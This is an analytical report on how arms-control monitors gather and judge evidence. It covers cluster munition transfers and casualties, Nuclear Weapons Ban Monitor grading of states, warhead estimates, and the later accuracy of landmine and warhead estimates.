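The simplest evidence of a transfer is an announcement by the sender. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. The researchers could identify the type of weapon from the first five announcements but not from the last two, and the United States never disclosed the quantities. German journalists found that shells had travelled from a US Army depot at Miesau, Germany, through Germany and Poland on their way to Ukraine.

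Governments must sometimes tell their legislatures about a sale before it happens. On 6 August 2026 the *Congressional Record* published a US State Department notice of a planned delivery to Ukraine. It covered nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, which Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies would move from Türkiye. The 2026 edition was about to go to the printer, so the researchers put the plan in a footnote. Because Bulgaria is a State Party, the notice is important even before anything moves, but it does not prove delivery. Press reports also said that Greece planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another State Party, but the researchers could not confirm that the shipment took place.

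When neither the supplier nor the recipient announces a transfer, remnants may be the only evidence of it. People have found unexploded Chinese submunitions in Iraq, Israel, Lebanon and Sudan, which suggests that China or a later owner exported them. The remnants don't show when they were exported or who handled them along the way. The supplier is even harder to identify when the remnants are of Soviet design, since at least 36 states reportedly hold or have held Soviet or Russian cluster munitions.

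### North Korean submunitions in Ukraine

In early May 2025, Ukrainian soldiers posted photographs of an unexploded submunition found after an attack on their position. It was a small cylinder, similar to the American M42, with Korean writing on it. A Monitor researcher in South Korea identified the marking as "JU-90", from *Juche*, North Korea's state ideology, although part of the word was unclear in the photograph. This was the first public evidence that North Korea made cluster munitions and that they had left the country.

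It did not show that Russia had received them, because North Korean troops were fighting alongside the Russians and could have brought the weapon with them. The 2025 edition left both explanations open.

That September, police in Kherson published photographs of unexploded North Korean submunitions found in the city's coastal areas, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia shells Ukraine's Kherson with North Korean clusters* (2025). Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, then travelled to Ukraine and examined a North Korean submunition on a Russian drone found near Kherson on 23 September, The New York Times reported. CNN covered the group's findings in *North Korean submunition found in drone used to attack Ukraine, report finds* (Nicholls, 2025). Korean characters on the submunition showed that it was made in Juche 89, or 2000. It came from a rocket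 artillery system, and someone had attached it to the drone with a wooden stick, wire and duct tape.

The 2026 edition went further and reported evidence that North Korea had transferred cluster munitions to Russia, whose forces used them in Ukraine in 2025. The drone is much stronger evidence of a transfer than the first photographs were. Someone had adapted the submunition to Russian equipment, so it is harder to argue that North Korean gunners fired it from their own weapons.

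The transfer itself is still an inference from objects found at the destination. The researchers say the exact timing is unclear, and the date of manufacture doesn't help much, because a submunition made in 2000 could have left North Korea at any time in the next 25 years. A few duds also can't show how many submunitions the country sent, or whether it sent them loose or in complete rockets and shells.

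### The Israeli contract with the United States

The main evidence in this case is a public procurement record. In September 2025 the US Army awarded a contract to Tomer, an arms company owned by the Israeli government, without inviting other bids. HigherGov's copy of the record, *W15QKN25D0031* (2025), describes the work as making, testing and delivering the XM1208, a 155-millimetre "advanced submunition" shell. The Army had committed $210.5 million of a possible $829.1 million, and most of the work would take place in Israel.

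The entry was public for about four months before a journalist reported it in The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). Three days later, Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) still referred to "reported plans". By September the Monitor listed the contract as fact, which the procurement record supports. The Monitor describes it as a three-year contract, but the entry describes a five-year contract with orders possible until September 2029, so the three years probably refer to the first order.

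US Army papers show that the XM1208 shell is the Israeli M999 under a new name. The privately owned company Elbit acquired the M999's maker in 2018 and later said that it had stopped producing the weapon, which appeared to end cluster munition production in Israel. But a 2024 Army publication lists Elbit as a production partner for the XM1208. Neither Elbit nor the Army immediately answered The Intercept's questions about this, so Elbit's role is unproved.

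Calling the XM1208 a cluster munition is also a legal judgment, and the 2025 edition said only that the new American weapons may fall under the treaty's definition. Each shell carries nine submunitions. The convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten, but only if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic features that destroy or disable it if it fails. The Army describes submunitions that burst in the air and each throw out 1,200 pieces of tungsten. That does not seem like a weapon for a single target, so the shell probably does not qualify for the exemption. The Army's standard, a failure rate below 1%, is not one of the treaty's tests.

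The press release for the 2026 edition says that Israel "resumed production" under the contract. The contract proves that Tomer agreed to make the shells and that the Army set money aside to pay for them, but not that any finished shells have left a factory or reached the United States. The German summary says more precisely that Israel signed a contract for production and later transfer.

### Allegations against Israel and the United States

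Nicolo Scarpat, a policy researcher for the Monitor, told The National (2026) of allegations that Israel had used cluster munitions in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, and that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran in 2026. The Monitor could not independently verify any of these allegations. The evidence differs greatly between the three places.

In Lebanon, some of the early evidence of cluster munition use had another explanation. In September 2024, a photograph from the south of the country showed a Chinese-made submunition. This type has a ribbon that unfurls to steady it as it falls, but in a second photograph the ribbon was still neatly folded. The researchers concluded that an Israeli strike on a Hezbollah weapons store had probably thrown the submunitions out of their containers, which would mean that Israel caused the contamination without firing a cluster munition.

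Later photographs are harder to explain this way. *The Guardian* published pictures of a spent M999 shell in Lebanon. The specialist whose note accompanies OSMP (2025) identified part of an Israeli Ra'am Eitan missile in another image, partly from the yellow diamonds that mark it as a cluster munition. Other markings appear to show that the missile was made in 2017, which would rule out its use in Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. The photographs strongly suggest that Israeli forces fired these weapons in the recent fighting.

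The Monitor still lists the allegation as unverified, and the summary of its findings doesn't explain why. Its researchers may want firmer evidence of where and when the photographs were taken. On its face, the evidence looks about as good as some of the photographs they accept from Myanmar, although in Myanmar they can also point to a long series of attacks. Without published criteria for verification, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers are being properly cautious about Israel or holding its accusers to a higher standard.

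The evidence about Palestine is weaker. In September 2024 the Palestinian delegation told the convention's members that Israeli air strikes on Gaza had caused documented injuries similar to those from cluster bombs. Many weapons throw out metal fragments, so wounds alone cannot show which weapon caused them.

The summary of the 2026 findings mentions reports of cluster munition use in Iran but no remnants, dates or places. Even a remnant might not show who was responsible. Israel and the United States both attacked Iran, and either could have fired an American-made cluster munition, since the United States has exported them to Israel in the past. The researchers confirmed that Iran used cluster munitions against Israel in the same war. Access probably explains part of the difference, since photographers could reach the impact sites in Israel and may have found that much harder in wartime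 Iran.

### Counting the casualties

The 2026 edition recorded at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, the Monitor's second-highest yearly total, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). MAG (2026) reported an increase of nearly 240%.

| Casualties recorded | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From attacks | 257 | 946 |
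| From remnants | 57 | 117 |
| Total | 314 | 1,063 |
| Ukraine only, from attacks | 193 | 902 |

Attacks in Ukraine account for about 95% of the increase. The other 44 people hurt in attacks in 2025 were in Myanmar.

The 2024 total of 314 casualties covers only civilians, because the researchers found reports of military casualties too unreliable to include. The 2025 total also includes some people who were not civilians. Civilians made up 87% of the casualties whose status the researchers knew that year. If that share held for the whole total, about 925 civilians were killed or injured in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 figure.

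Many reports of attacks give no casualty number. For 2024, the researchers found about 40 such attacks in Ukraine in the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project's database. They do not estimate how many people these attacks hurt, so the attacks add nothing to the casualty total. They record them separately from attacks in which sources reported that nobody was hurt, so readers can see that the number is missing and the researchers can add casualties if better information arrives. The leader of the team told UN News that this may take years (*Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running*, 2025).

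The researchers also leave out numbers they cannot corroborate. For 2024 these included estimates of about 180 Russian and Ukrainian soldiers killed, and 116 civilian casualties that Russian sources blamed on Ukrainian attacks inside Russia. Including both would have nearly doubled the total of 314. The rule keeps propaganda out of the count, but it is also likely to exclude real victims in places closed to independent investigators.

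Cluster munition casualties are also hard to count when an attack involves several kinds of weapon. A Russian attack on the town of Dobropillia on 7 March 2025 killed 11 civilians and injured 48. UN investigators concluded that one of the weapons, a multiple rocket launcher, had probably fired cluster munitions and that these caused "a significant number" of the 59 casualties, but they did not specify how many.

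## How does the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor judge states that never joined?

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor contains a good deal of legal argument as well as fact-finding, because deciding what the TPNW's words cover is usually harder than establishing the facts, especially for the allies of nuclear-armed states. The central facts are less often in doubt than they are for mines and cluster munitions, where researchers spend most of their effort finding out what happened and who did it. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed governments openly say they have the weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

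### From treaty text to grade

Norwegian People's Aid and its outside experts start by interpreting the treaty. They count eleven prohibitions in Article 1 but treat development and production as one, which leaves ten. For each, they publish notes on what it covers. Under "develop", for example, they include computer modelling of warheads and test flights of missiles designed to carry them. They exclude the aircraft and submarines that carry the weapons, apart from parts designed specifically for launching them. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium counts only if the purpose is to build nuclear explosives.

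The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor then compares each government's conduct over the year with each interpretation. It covers all 197 states entitled to join the treaty: the 193 UN members, the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue. This requires 1,970 judgements a year, most of which are easy.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor rates states not party as "compatible" or "non-compatible" with each prohibition, whereas it rates States Parties and signatories as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Its researchers mark a state "of concern" when developments there point to a potential breach and need close watching. A state that fails any one of the ten tests counts as non-compatible overall.

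The first editions did not make this distinction. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2019* (2019) used "compliance" in a broad sense for every state, and listed 42 as non-compliant before the treaty was in force. The current wording is fairer to governments that never joined. The Monitor still groups signatories with States Parties, although signatories are not yet bound by the full treaty.

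The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor grades governments on what they do, whatever they think of the treaty. Ukraine votes against the TPNW at the UN, but the Monitor rates its conduct as compatible with the treaty. It rates Iran's conduct "of concern", even though Iran votes in favour.

### The results for 2025

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found all 99 States Parties and signatories compliant with the treaty in 2025. Of the other 98 states, it rated 53 as compatible with the treaty, 43 as not compatible, and two, Iran and Saudi Arabia, as "of concern".

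| Prohibition | States not compatible in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developing, producing or otherwise acquiring | 9 |
| Possessing or stockpiling | 9 |
| Testing | 0 |
| Transferring | 1 (United States) |
| Receiving transfer or control | 1 (United Kingdom) |
| Using | 0 |
| Threatening to use | 0 |
| Assisting, encouraging or inducing | 38 |
| Seeking or receiving assistance | 12 |
| Allowing stationing, installation or deployment | 7 |

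The 43 are the nine nuclear-armed states, 33 umbrella states and the Marshall Islands. Thirty-two of them are in Europe.

The total was 45 a year earlier, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2025). It fell because of changes involving Armenia and Kazakhstan, although no government gave up a weapon. The researchers stopped counting Armenia as an umbrella state because it had suspended its involvement in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance. Kazakhstan's grade improved because no Russian missile appears to have landed on its test range that year.

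Iran is an obvious case for the "of concern" label. In June 2025, just before Israeli and American air strikes, it had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The case for Saudi Arabia is weaker. It has uranium ore, plans for reactors, and missiles that could carry a warhead. Its crown prince has also long said the kingdom would match an Iranian bomb.

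The researchers put South Korea in a milder category, "national debates to watch". Its foreign minister said in February 2025 that nuclear weapons were "not off the table", though its president rejected the idea in December. The researchers say they listed Iran and Saudi Arabia because both have a latent ability to build a weapon. But South Korea builds nuclear power reactors for export, and is surely closer to that ability than Saudi Arabia.

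A clean grade means only that the researchers found no public evidence of prohibited conduct. They warn that military secrecy probably leaves gaps in their findings on assistance.

### How analysts count warheads

The Federation of American Scientists supplies the warhead estimates. Its analysts put the world total at 12,187 in early 2026. Of these, 9,745 were available for military use, and the other 2,442 were retired and waiting for dismantlement. Warheads count as "deployed" if they are on a missile or submarine, or at a base with the aircraft or missiles that would carry them.

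| State | Total | Available for use | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Nobody outside these governments can count their warheads directly, so analysts combine several kinds of indirect evidence. They can start from a government's published figure if there is one. For example, the United States disclosed its stockpile size in 2024, although the second Trump administration had not continued the practice by early 2026.

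Otherwise, analysts estimate warhead numbers largely from delivery vehicles. They identify the missiles, aircraft and submarines that have a nuclear role, estimate how many warheads each type carries, and add any held in reserve. For France, they assign 240 warheads to submarines, 40 to air force jets and 10 to naval jets, for a total of 290 available for use. For closed programmes such as North Korea's, they can also estimate how many warheads the country could have built at most from the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium it is thought to have made.

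Satellite images help the analysts count delivery vehicles. China has built about 350 new missile silos, which are hard to hide. The images do not show how many silos hold missiles or how many of those missiles have warheads. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. The analysts assign 240 warheads to China's silo-based missiles, fewer than one for each new silo, so they must assume that many of the silos are empty or hold missiles without warheads. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate for China could be off by more than a hundred warheads.

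Between 2022 and 2024, the Pentagon referred in its budget papers to a "potential surety mission" at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England. "Surety" is the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. The papers are good evidence that the base was being prepared to store American bombs, but they don't show that any had arrived.

The total of 12,187 is less precise than it looks because it is the sum of nine estimates, some very rough. The researchers advise readers to look at trends over several years, since maintenance and replacement schedules can raise or lower a country's number. For instance, the 80 retired warheads in France's total will probably be counted only until France dismantles them.

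Official disclosures, which give outsiders an occasional check on their estimates, are becoming rarer. Britain stopped publishing its number of deployed warheads in 2021, and France said in March 2026 that it would no longer give exact warhead numbers. New START, the treaty that provided some information about Russian and American forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States has published useful estimates of Chinese and Russian arsenals since 2018, but it is a rival of both countries and has a motive to justify its own spending.

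This uncertainty does not affect the grades. The researchers count even one nuclear weapon as a stockpile, so China fails the test for possession whether it has 400 warheads or 800.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor relies on other organisations' sensors to detect nuclear tests. The United States alleges that China carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that runs the global test-monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. A finding that nobody tested in 2025 therefore can't exclude a very small test.

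The Monitor sometimes reaches a legal finding without establishing what looks like the central fact. It lists Belarus and the United Kingdom among the seven states that allow another country to station nuclear weapons on their soil, but says that nobody has confirmed that Russian warheads are in Belarus, and that it is still not known whether American bombs have returned to the United Kingdom. Belarus at least says it has the weapons. The finding against the United Kingdom rests on preparations, so it seems premature unless "allow" covers giving permission before any weapons arrive.

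### When does an ally assist or encourage?

Article 1(1)(e) forbids a State Party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The Monitor sets four conditions for assistance. The conduct must have a causal link to a prohibited activity and contribute significantly to it, though the contribution need not be essential. The activity must be under way or close in time. The government must also know that its conduct would help the activity in the ordinary course of events.

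Encouragement is easier to establish. It means persuading or trying to persuade someone to begin or continue a prohibited activity, and a policy document can be enough. The encouragement continues until the government clearly withdraws it or other events supersede it. Inducement means offering something in return for the prohibited activity.

In 2025, 38 states failed this test: all 33 umbrella states, four nuclear-armed states that help one another or their allies (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Marshall Islands, where American test missiles land. The Monitor sorts the umbrella states' conduct into seven types.

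| Conduct | Umbrella states in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Endorsing doctrines that support nuclear weapons | 33 |
| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 |
| Providing forces for nuclear missions, such as aircraft | 15 |
| Joining nuclear strike exercises | 13 |
| Logistical and technical support, such as guarding bases | 6 |
| Allowing companies to make or maintain key components | 5 |
| State ownership of such companies, or other finance | 4 |

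The first two types account for the size of the total. Every NATO member has endorsed the alliance's 2022 Strategic Concept, which supports possessing and potentially using nuclear weapons. All members except France sit on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Iceland, which has no army, is on the list only for these two reasons. Belarus, Germany and Italy are in all seven categories.

Some of the findings are weaker than the table suggests. The Monitor states that all 33 umbrella states took part in nuclear planning in 2025, but a page later it says that Australia has no formal consultations on nuclear planning with the United States. It bases its finding on Australia's past role in an American nuclear exercise and the possibility of planning in "other forums". These are reasons to suspect Australia, but weak evidence that it took part in nuclear planning in 2025.

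The finding on Spain's state ownership depends on a generous reading of "significant". At the end of 2024 the Spanish government held 4.08% of Airbus, whose defence division owns 37.5% of MBDA, the maker of France's nuclear-armed cruise missiles. That gives Spain an indirect interest of about 1.5% in MBDA. Airbus's defence division also owns half of ArianeGroup, which maintains France's submarine missiles. The researchers argue that no fixed percentage can define a significant holding, because influence depends on who else owns shares and on national company law. This is reasonable, but they don't show how much influence Spain has.

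The Monitor's researchers are more cautious about exercises with aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. In March 2025, for example, Norwegian fighters escorted an American B-52 bomber low over Oslo. The researchers could not tell whether such flights were meant as nuclear demonstrations, so they did not count any of them as a conflict with the treaty.

Some allied governments defend their seats on the Nuclear Planning Group as a way to influence the nuclear-armed members. The researchers reply that there is little evidence of such influence, and cite scholars who call the group a "largely symbolic forum". They may be right, but if the group mostly approves decisions made elsewhere, attending it is a weak form of planning. Their own finding then has to rest on encouragement, since even a symbolic seat can signal support for nuclear weapons.

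Governments and researchers also disagree about whether a NATO member could join the TPNW. Norway's foreign ministry concluded in a 2018 review that joining would conflict with Norway's NATO commitments. The researchers answer that the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons and that members have often added footnotes to alliance documents they disagreed with. They argue that a member could join the TPNW and stay in NATO if it rejected the possession and use of nuclear weapons on its behalf and stopped taking part in nuclear activities. This is a plausible reading of both treaties, but the ministry's objection is partly political, because allies might regard such a footnote as disloyal even if it was lawful.

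### What counts as a threat?

The researchers read the ban on threats much more narrowly. A threat must have a specific target and be credible, by which they mean that it comes from someone who can direct or authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A general statement of when a country might use its weapons does not qualify. But a threat can be implicit, and in a tense situation a missile test or a show of force could amount to one.

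By this standard, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found that in 2024 North Korea openly threatened to use nuclear weapons against South Korea, and Russia implicitly threatened to use them against Ukraine. It found no threats in 2025, although several statements sounded like threats.

In spring 2025, after India suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, Pakistan's ambassador to Russia said that his country would use both conventional and nuclear weapons if India cut off its water. A Pakistani minister said that Pakistan kept 130 missiles for India. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor accepts that these were open threats against a named country. It did not count them as breaches because it could not establish that anyone with authority over the weapons had endorsed them, which outsiders have little chance of learning.

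In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump of "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike automatically. The Monitor's researchers did not count this as a threat because Medvedev has no practical power over the weapons. But their notes say that a threat would typically come from a senior official or a leading member of the ruling party, and Medvedev was then chairman of the ruling party. They probably mean that rank matters only as a sign of authority over the weapons, but the notes could be clearer.

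Trump treated Medvedev's words as a threat and ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions". An American president can authorise nuclear use, and Russia was the evident target. Trump did not specify whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons, and the order may have been a defensive precaution. It still looks closer to the researchers' idea of a non-verbal threat than anything Medvedev wrote, but they describe it without testing it against their criteria.

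The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor explains that the year's four large nuclear exercises, two led by Russia and two involving NATO forces, were not threats, because the organisers had announced them to potential adversaries well in advance.

Some experts would go further and treat nuclear deterrence itself as an unlawful threat, since it depends on a willingness to use the weapons. Under that reading, all nine nuclear-armed states would breach this standard every year. The researchers reject it because the treaty's verb, "threaten to use", suggests a specific act. They add that the ban on possession already makes deterrence practices illegal for members. Anti-nuclear campaigners contribute to the research, so the Ban Monitor's rejection of the reading that would most help their cause is some evidence of its independence.

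### Kazakhstan's test range

Kazakhstan is the only State Party that the researchers have accused in recent editions. It gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union and is one of the treaty's strongest supporters. But Russia leases the Sary-Shagan test range there, and on 11 April 2023 it fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a training warhead from its own territory at a target on the range. This was the first such test at the site since 2019, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russian ICBM Test Raises Questions for Kazakhstan* (2023).

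The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2019) reported that critics were already accusing Kazakhstan of relying on Russian nuclear weapons through the Collective Security Treaty Organization, and of breaking the ban by letting Russia test missile defences on its soil. The Ban Monitor's researchers do not accept the first accusation. The alliance has never adopted an official document giving it a nuclear role, and Kazakhstan has promised in a regional treaty not to assist or encourage the development or possession of nuclear weapons.

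Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who also contributes to the Ban Monitor, made a distinction relevant to the second charge. He wrote the day after the launch that one could argue the TPNW allows testing missile defences, but that intercontinental missiles are dedicated to delivering nuclear weapons.

The Ban Monitor's researchers responded the same day, saying that Kazakhstan's actions were not consistent with the treaty and urging it to ask Russia to stop testing nuclear-capable missiles there. Kazakhstan's embassy in Brussels replied that nobody was placing, testing or using nuclear weapons, or indivisible parts of them, on Kazakh territory. The lease forbids nuclear weapons at the site.

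This is a good answer to a charge of stationing or testing nuclear weapons, but the charge was assistance. Russia's defence ministry said that the launch had confirmed technical solutions for new strategic missiles, which makes the link to weapons development hard to deny. Kazakhstan could hardly claim not to have known about the test, because under the lease the two governments agree on test schedules. Its best remaining argument is that a patch of empty land isn't a significant contribution, since Russia can fire its missiles elsewhere, but the researchers' test doesn't require the help to be essential. The Arms Control Association's *An Early Test for the TPNW* urged Kazakhstan to seek changes to the lease.

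Russia used the range again in April 2024, and the researchers graded Kazakhstan non-compliant on assistance for that year. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's country profile, *Kazakhstan*, records that the government still denied any breach. The researchers graded Kazakhstan compliant for 2025 because Russia does not appear to have tested there that year. The legal disagreement remains unresolved, and another launch would raise it again. Russia has been building a test site in Siberia that could spare Kazakhstan the problem, but does not appear to have used it yet.

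The researchers treat the Marshall Islands the same way. The country leases land to the United States, which fired three unarmed intercontinental missiles towards the country's Kwajalein Atoll in 2025. The researchers call its conduct "non-compatible" rather than "non-compliant", the term they used for Kazakhstan, because the Marshall Islands has not joined the treaty. They apply one rule to a host of Russian tests and a host of American ones, which is a point in favour of their method.

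### Grading a government against a treaty it rejects

For a state outside the TPNW, the grade shows what the government would have to change if it joined tomorrow. The 53 compatible states would not have to change anything to comply with the prohibitions. Albania would have to dissociate itself from NATO's nuclear language and leave the alliance's nuclear planning. Germany would also have to stop hosting American nuclear bombs and give up its role in delivering them, among other changes. This makes the grade useful even to someone who thinks that joining would be a mistake.

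Governments outside the treaty can object that the Ban Monitor treats them as breaking rules they never accepted. In December 2020, shortly before the TPNW took effect, NATO's governing council stated that the treaty would not change its members' legal obligations. The council also rejected any argument that the treaty contributes to customary international law, the body of rules that can bind states without a treaty. The Ban Monitor's separate labels are consistent with this position, but its text often is not. The 2026 edition says that all 33 umbrella states "contravened" Article 1(1)(e), which a state outside the treaty cannot do. Anyone grading AI development by governments outside a treaty would also need to avoid saying that those governments had violated it.

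The researchers occasionally allege that a state has breached a treaty that binds it. They argue that American exports of missiles and other parts for Britain's nuclear force violate the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and conflict with the TPNW. This is one of their more contestable findings. According to their own notes, a transfer requires all the key components of a weapon to change hands, so they did not count Russia's delivery of nuclear-capable missiles to Belarus. Britain leases its missiles from the United States but makes its own warheads. To cover the warheads, the researchers count detailed design information as an indirect transfer, and Britain's current warhead is based on an American design. The British government maintains that each country's next warhead is a "sovereign design".

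The choice of standard is also political. A government that believes deterrence prevents war will see a "non-compatible" grade as a description of its policy, perhaps even an accurate one. The grade still has value if readers can see which rule the researchers applied and to what conduct. The researchers also judge their sponsors. Norway's government helped pay for the 2019 edition, which lists Norway among the states that encourage prohibited acts.

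## How accurate have the reports been?

Nobody has published a systematic audit of the three monitors. Readers can judge their accuracy only from cases where better evidence emerged later, because a government released a figure, war gave outsiders access to its depots, or the researchers revised their own numbers. These cases are not a representative sample. A government has good reason to dispute an estimate that is too high but little reason to dispute one that is too low, so the known errors are probably skewed towards overestimates.

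Researchers can miss an event, accuse a government falsely or get a quantity wrong. They can also misread the law, although new facts rarely settle arguments about what the law means. Quantities are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the later figure with the earlier one.

### Mines in storage

Before the first Landmine Monitor came out in May 1999, the usual guess was that governments had 100 million antipersonnel mines in storage. Its researchers estimated more than 250 million. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch called this the first systematic and solid estimate, according to USINFO's *Landmine Monitor Report 1999* (1999).

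A fact sheet that Landmine Monitor issued around the end of that year gives the sources of the largest estimates. For China, the researchers interviewed officials who had negotiated with the Chinese about landmines. For Russia, several Russian officials told campaigners that the stockpile was 60 to 70 million mines, and a Russian press article and foreign government experts supported that figure. Belarus admitted only to "millions", but it expected destruction to cost tens of millions of dollars, so the researchers inferred that it probably had tens of millions of mines.

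| State | Estimate in 1999 | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|
| China | 110 million | Under 5 million (June 2014) |
| Russia | 60–70 million | 46 million for 2000; 26.5 million in November 2004 |
| Belarus | Probably tens of millions | 4.6 million (after it joined the treaty in 2003) |
| Greece | Perhaps more than 1 million | 1.56 million (after it joined the treaty in 2003) |

The estimate for Greece was about right, and the other three were much too high if the official figures are correct. The researchers had warned that their numbers for China, Russia and Belarus could be wrong by "millions, or even tens of millions", but their estimate for China was more than 100 million above the official figure. They had also reported that Chinese officials considered the estimate exaggerated.

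The mistake about Belarus probably came from assuming that a high disposal cost meant a large number of mines. Most of the country's mines were PFM mines, which Human Rights Watch describes as extremely dangerous to destroy because of their toxic liquid explosive. Their disposal requires elaborate pollution controls, so destroying a few million could cost as much as destroying a far larger stock of ordinary mines.

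In October 2004, Landmine Monitor (2004) revised its estimate of the Russian stockpile to 50 million mines. Russia gave its first official figure the next month, when the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told parliament that the stockpile had fallen from 46 million in 2000 to 26.5 million, according to Landmine Monitor's *Russian Federation*. The 1999 estimate was between 30% and 52% higher than the official figure for 2000, and the October 2004 estimate was nearly double the official figure for that year.

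### Are the official figures any better?

Outsiders can do little more than check whether a government's statements agree with one another. Ivanov's figures mean that Russia got rid of 19.5 million mines in less than five years. Russia had earlier reported destroying 16.8 million from 1996 to 2002, and military sources told the researchers of another 1.85 million in 2003. These numbers are compatible only if Russia destroyed hardly any mines before 2000, or if the 19.5 million includes mines that its troops laid in Chechnya.

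China's statements are harder to reconcile. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2022), China said in June 2014 that it had destroyed "several hundred thousand" old mines over the previous two decades. But in 1999 it had reported destroying more than 1.7 million. Both statements could be true if China destroyed most of those mines before 1994, or if it counted differently.

Neither number is large enough to explain a drop in the stockpile from 110 million to under five million, so either the old estimate or the new figure must be far off. The old estimate is more likely to be wrong because it came second-hand from interviews in 1995 and 1996, but China had given no further details by September 2022.

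Official counts can be wrong. Turkmenistan declared in 2003 that it was keeping 69,200 mines for training. Campaigners who went there in 2004 to watch the mines being destroyed discovered that it had 572,200. The government had counted the containers of scatterable mines instead of the mines inside them. A government may also lose track of what it has. Landmine Monitor (2023) reported that the Ukrainian sites that once stored 3.3 million mines had come under Russian attack or were in areas that Ukraine was retaking, and that the government had asked for time to do an audit.

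Another problem is that old official figures stay in the reports long after they have stopped being accurate. In 2004 Ivanov expected Russia to destroy about 23.5 million of its 26.5 million mines between 2005 and 2015, which would have left about three million. Russia said in 2010 that it had destroyed 10 million mines, including types other than antipersonnel mines, and since 2022 it has laid mines across Ukraine, some of them newly made. The 2025 edition of the Landmine Monitor still listed Russia's stockpile as 26.5 million. The estimate for India was four to five million in 1999, 2004 and 2019, even though its army laid mines on a huge scale along the border with Pakistan in 2001 and 2002.

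This affects the best-known figure about stockpiles, the fall from about 160 million mines in states outside the treaty to fewer than 50 million. The 2025 edition dates the 160 million to 1999, but the researchers' estimate at that time was 225 to 250 million. The 160 million figure appears in Landmine Monitor (2005). It almost exactly equals the sum of the estimates then available for six countries: China (110 million), Russia (26.5 million), the United States (10.4 million), Pakistan (6 million), India (4 to 5 million) and South Korea (2 million).

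China's 2014 statement accounts for most of the later decline. The United States lowered the estimate by about seven million more the same year by disclosing that it had three million mines, not more than 10 million. The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) nevertheless describes stockpiles as "much reduced". That is true of States Parties, which have reported destroying more than 55 million mines, but for states outside the treaty, most of the change comes from revised estimates.

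### Nuclear warheads

The Federation of American Scientists has estimated the size of the American nuclear stockpile much more accurately. The US government has declassified the total several times, so the official figures can be compared directly with estimates the group had already published.

| Official count for | Analysts' estimate | Official total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 87 too high |
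| September 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 50 too high |
| September 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 40 too low |

All three estimates were within 2% of the official total. The first is the most impressive, because the government had been keeping the number secret. But Kristensen explains in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the analysts had some official help, because the government had announced the size of its planned cuts in percentages.

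The later tests were easier because the analysts already knew the official total for September 2017, which was 3,822 warheads, and by 2023 they also knew the total for 2020. Repeating the last published total would have been off by 72 warheads in 2020 and by two in 2023, and the analysts' estimate for 2023 was no improvement on that.

The analysts were much less accurate about retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, which are not part of the military stockpile. In early 2021 they estimated 1,750, but the official figure was about 2,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* explains that the analysts had assumed the United States was still dismantling about 300 warheads a year, when the rate had fallen well below that.

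Three years later they estimated 1,336 warheads, but the official figure was again about 2,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. They had made the same kind of mistake, this time missing a third of the warheads. The government had dismantled only 69 in 2023.

The group's 2026 estimates imply about 1,340 retired American warheads. The United States would have had to dismantle roughly 650 warheads in a little over two years to get down to that number from 2,000. Unless the pace of dismantlement has increased sharply, the American total is probably still several hundred too low.

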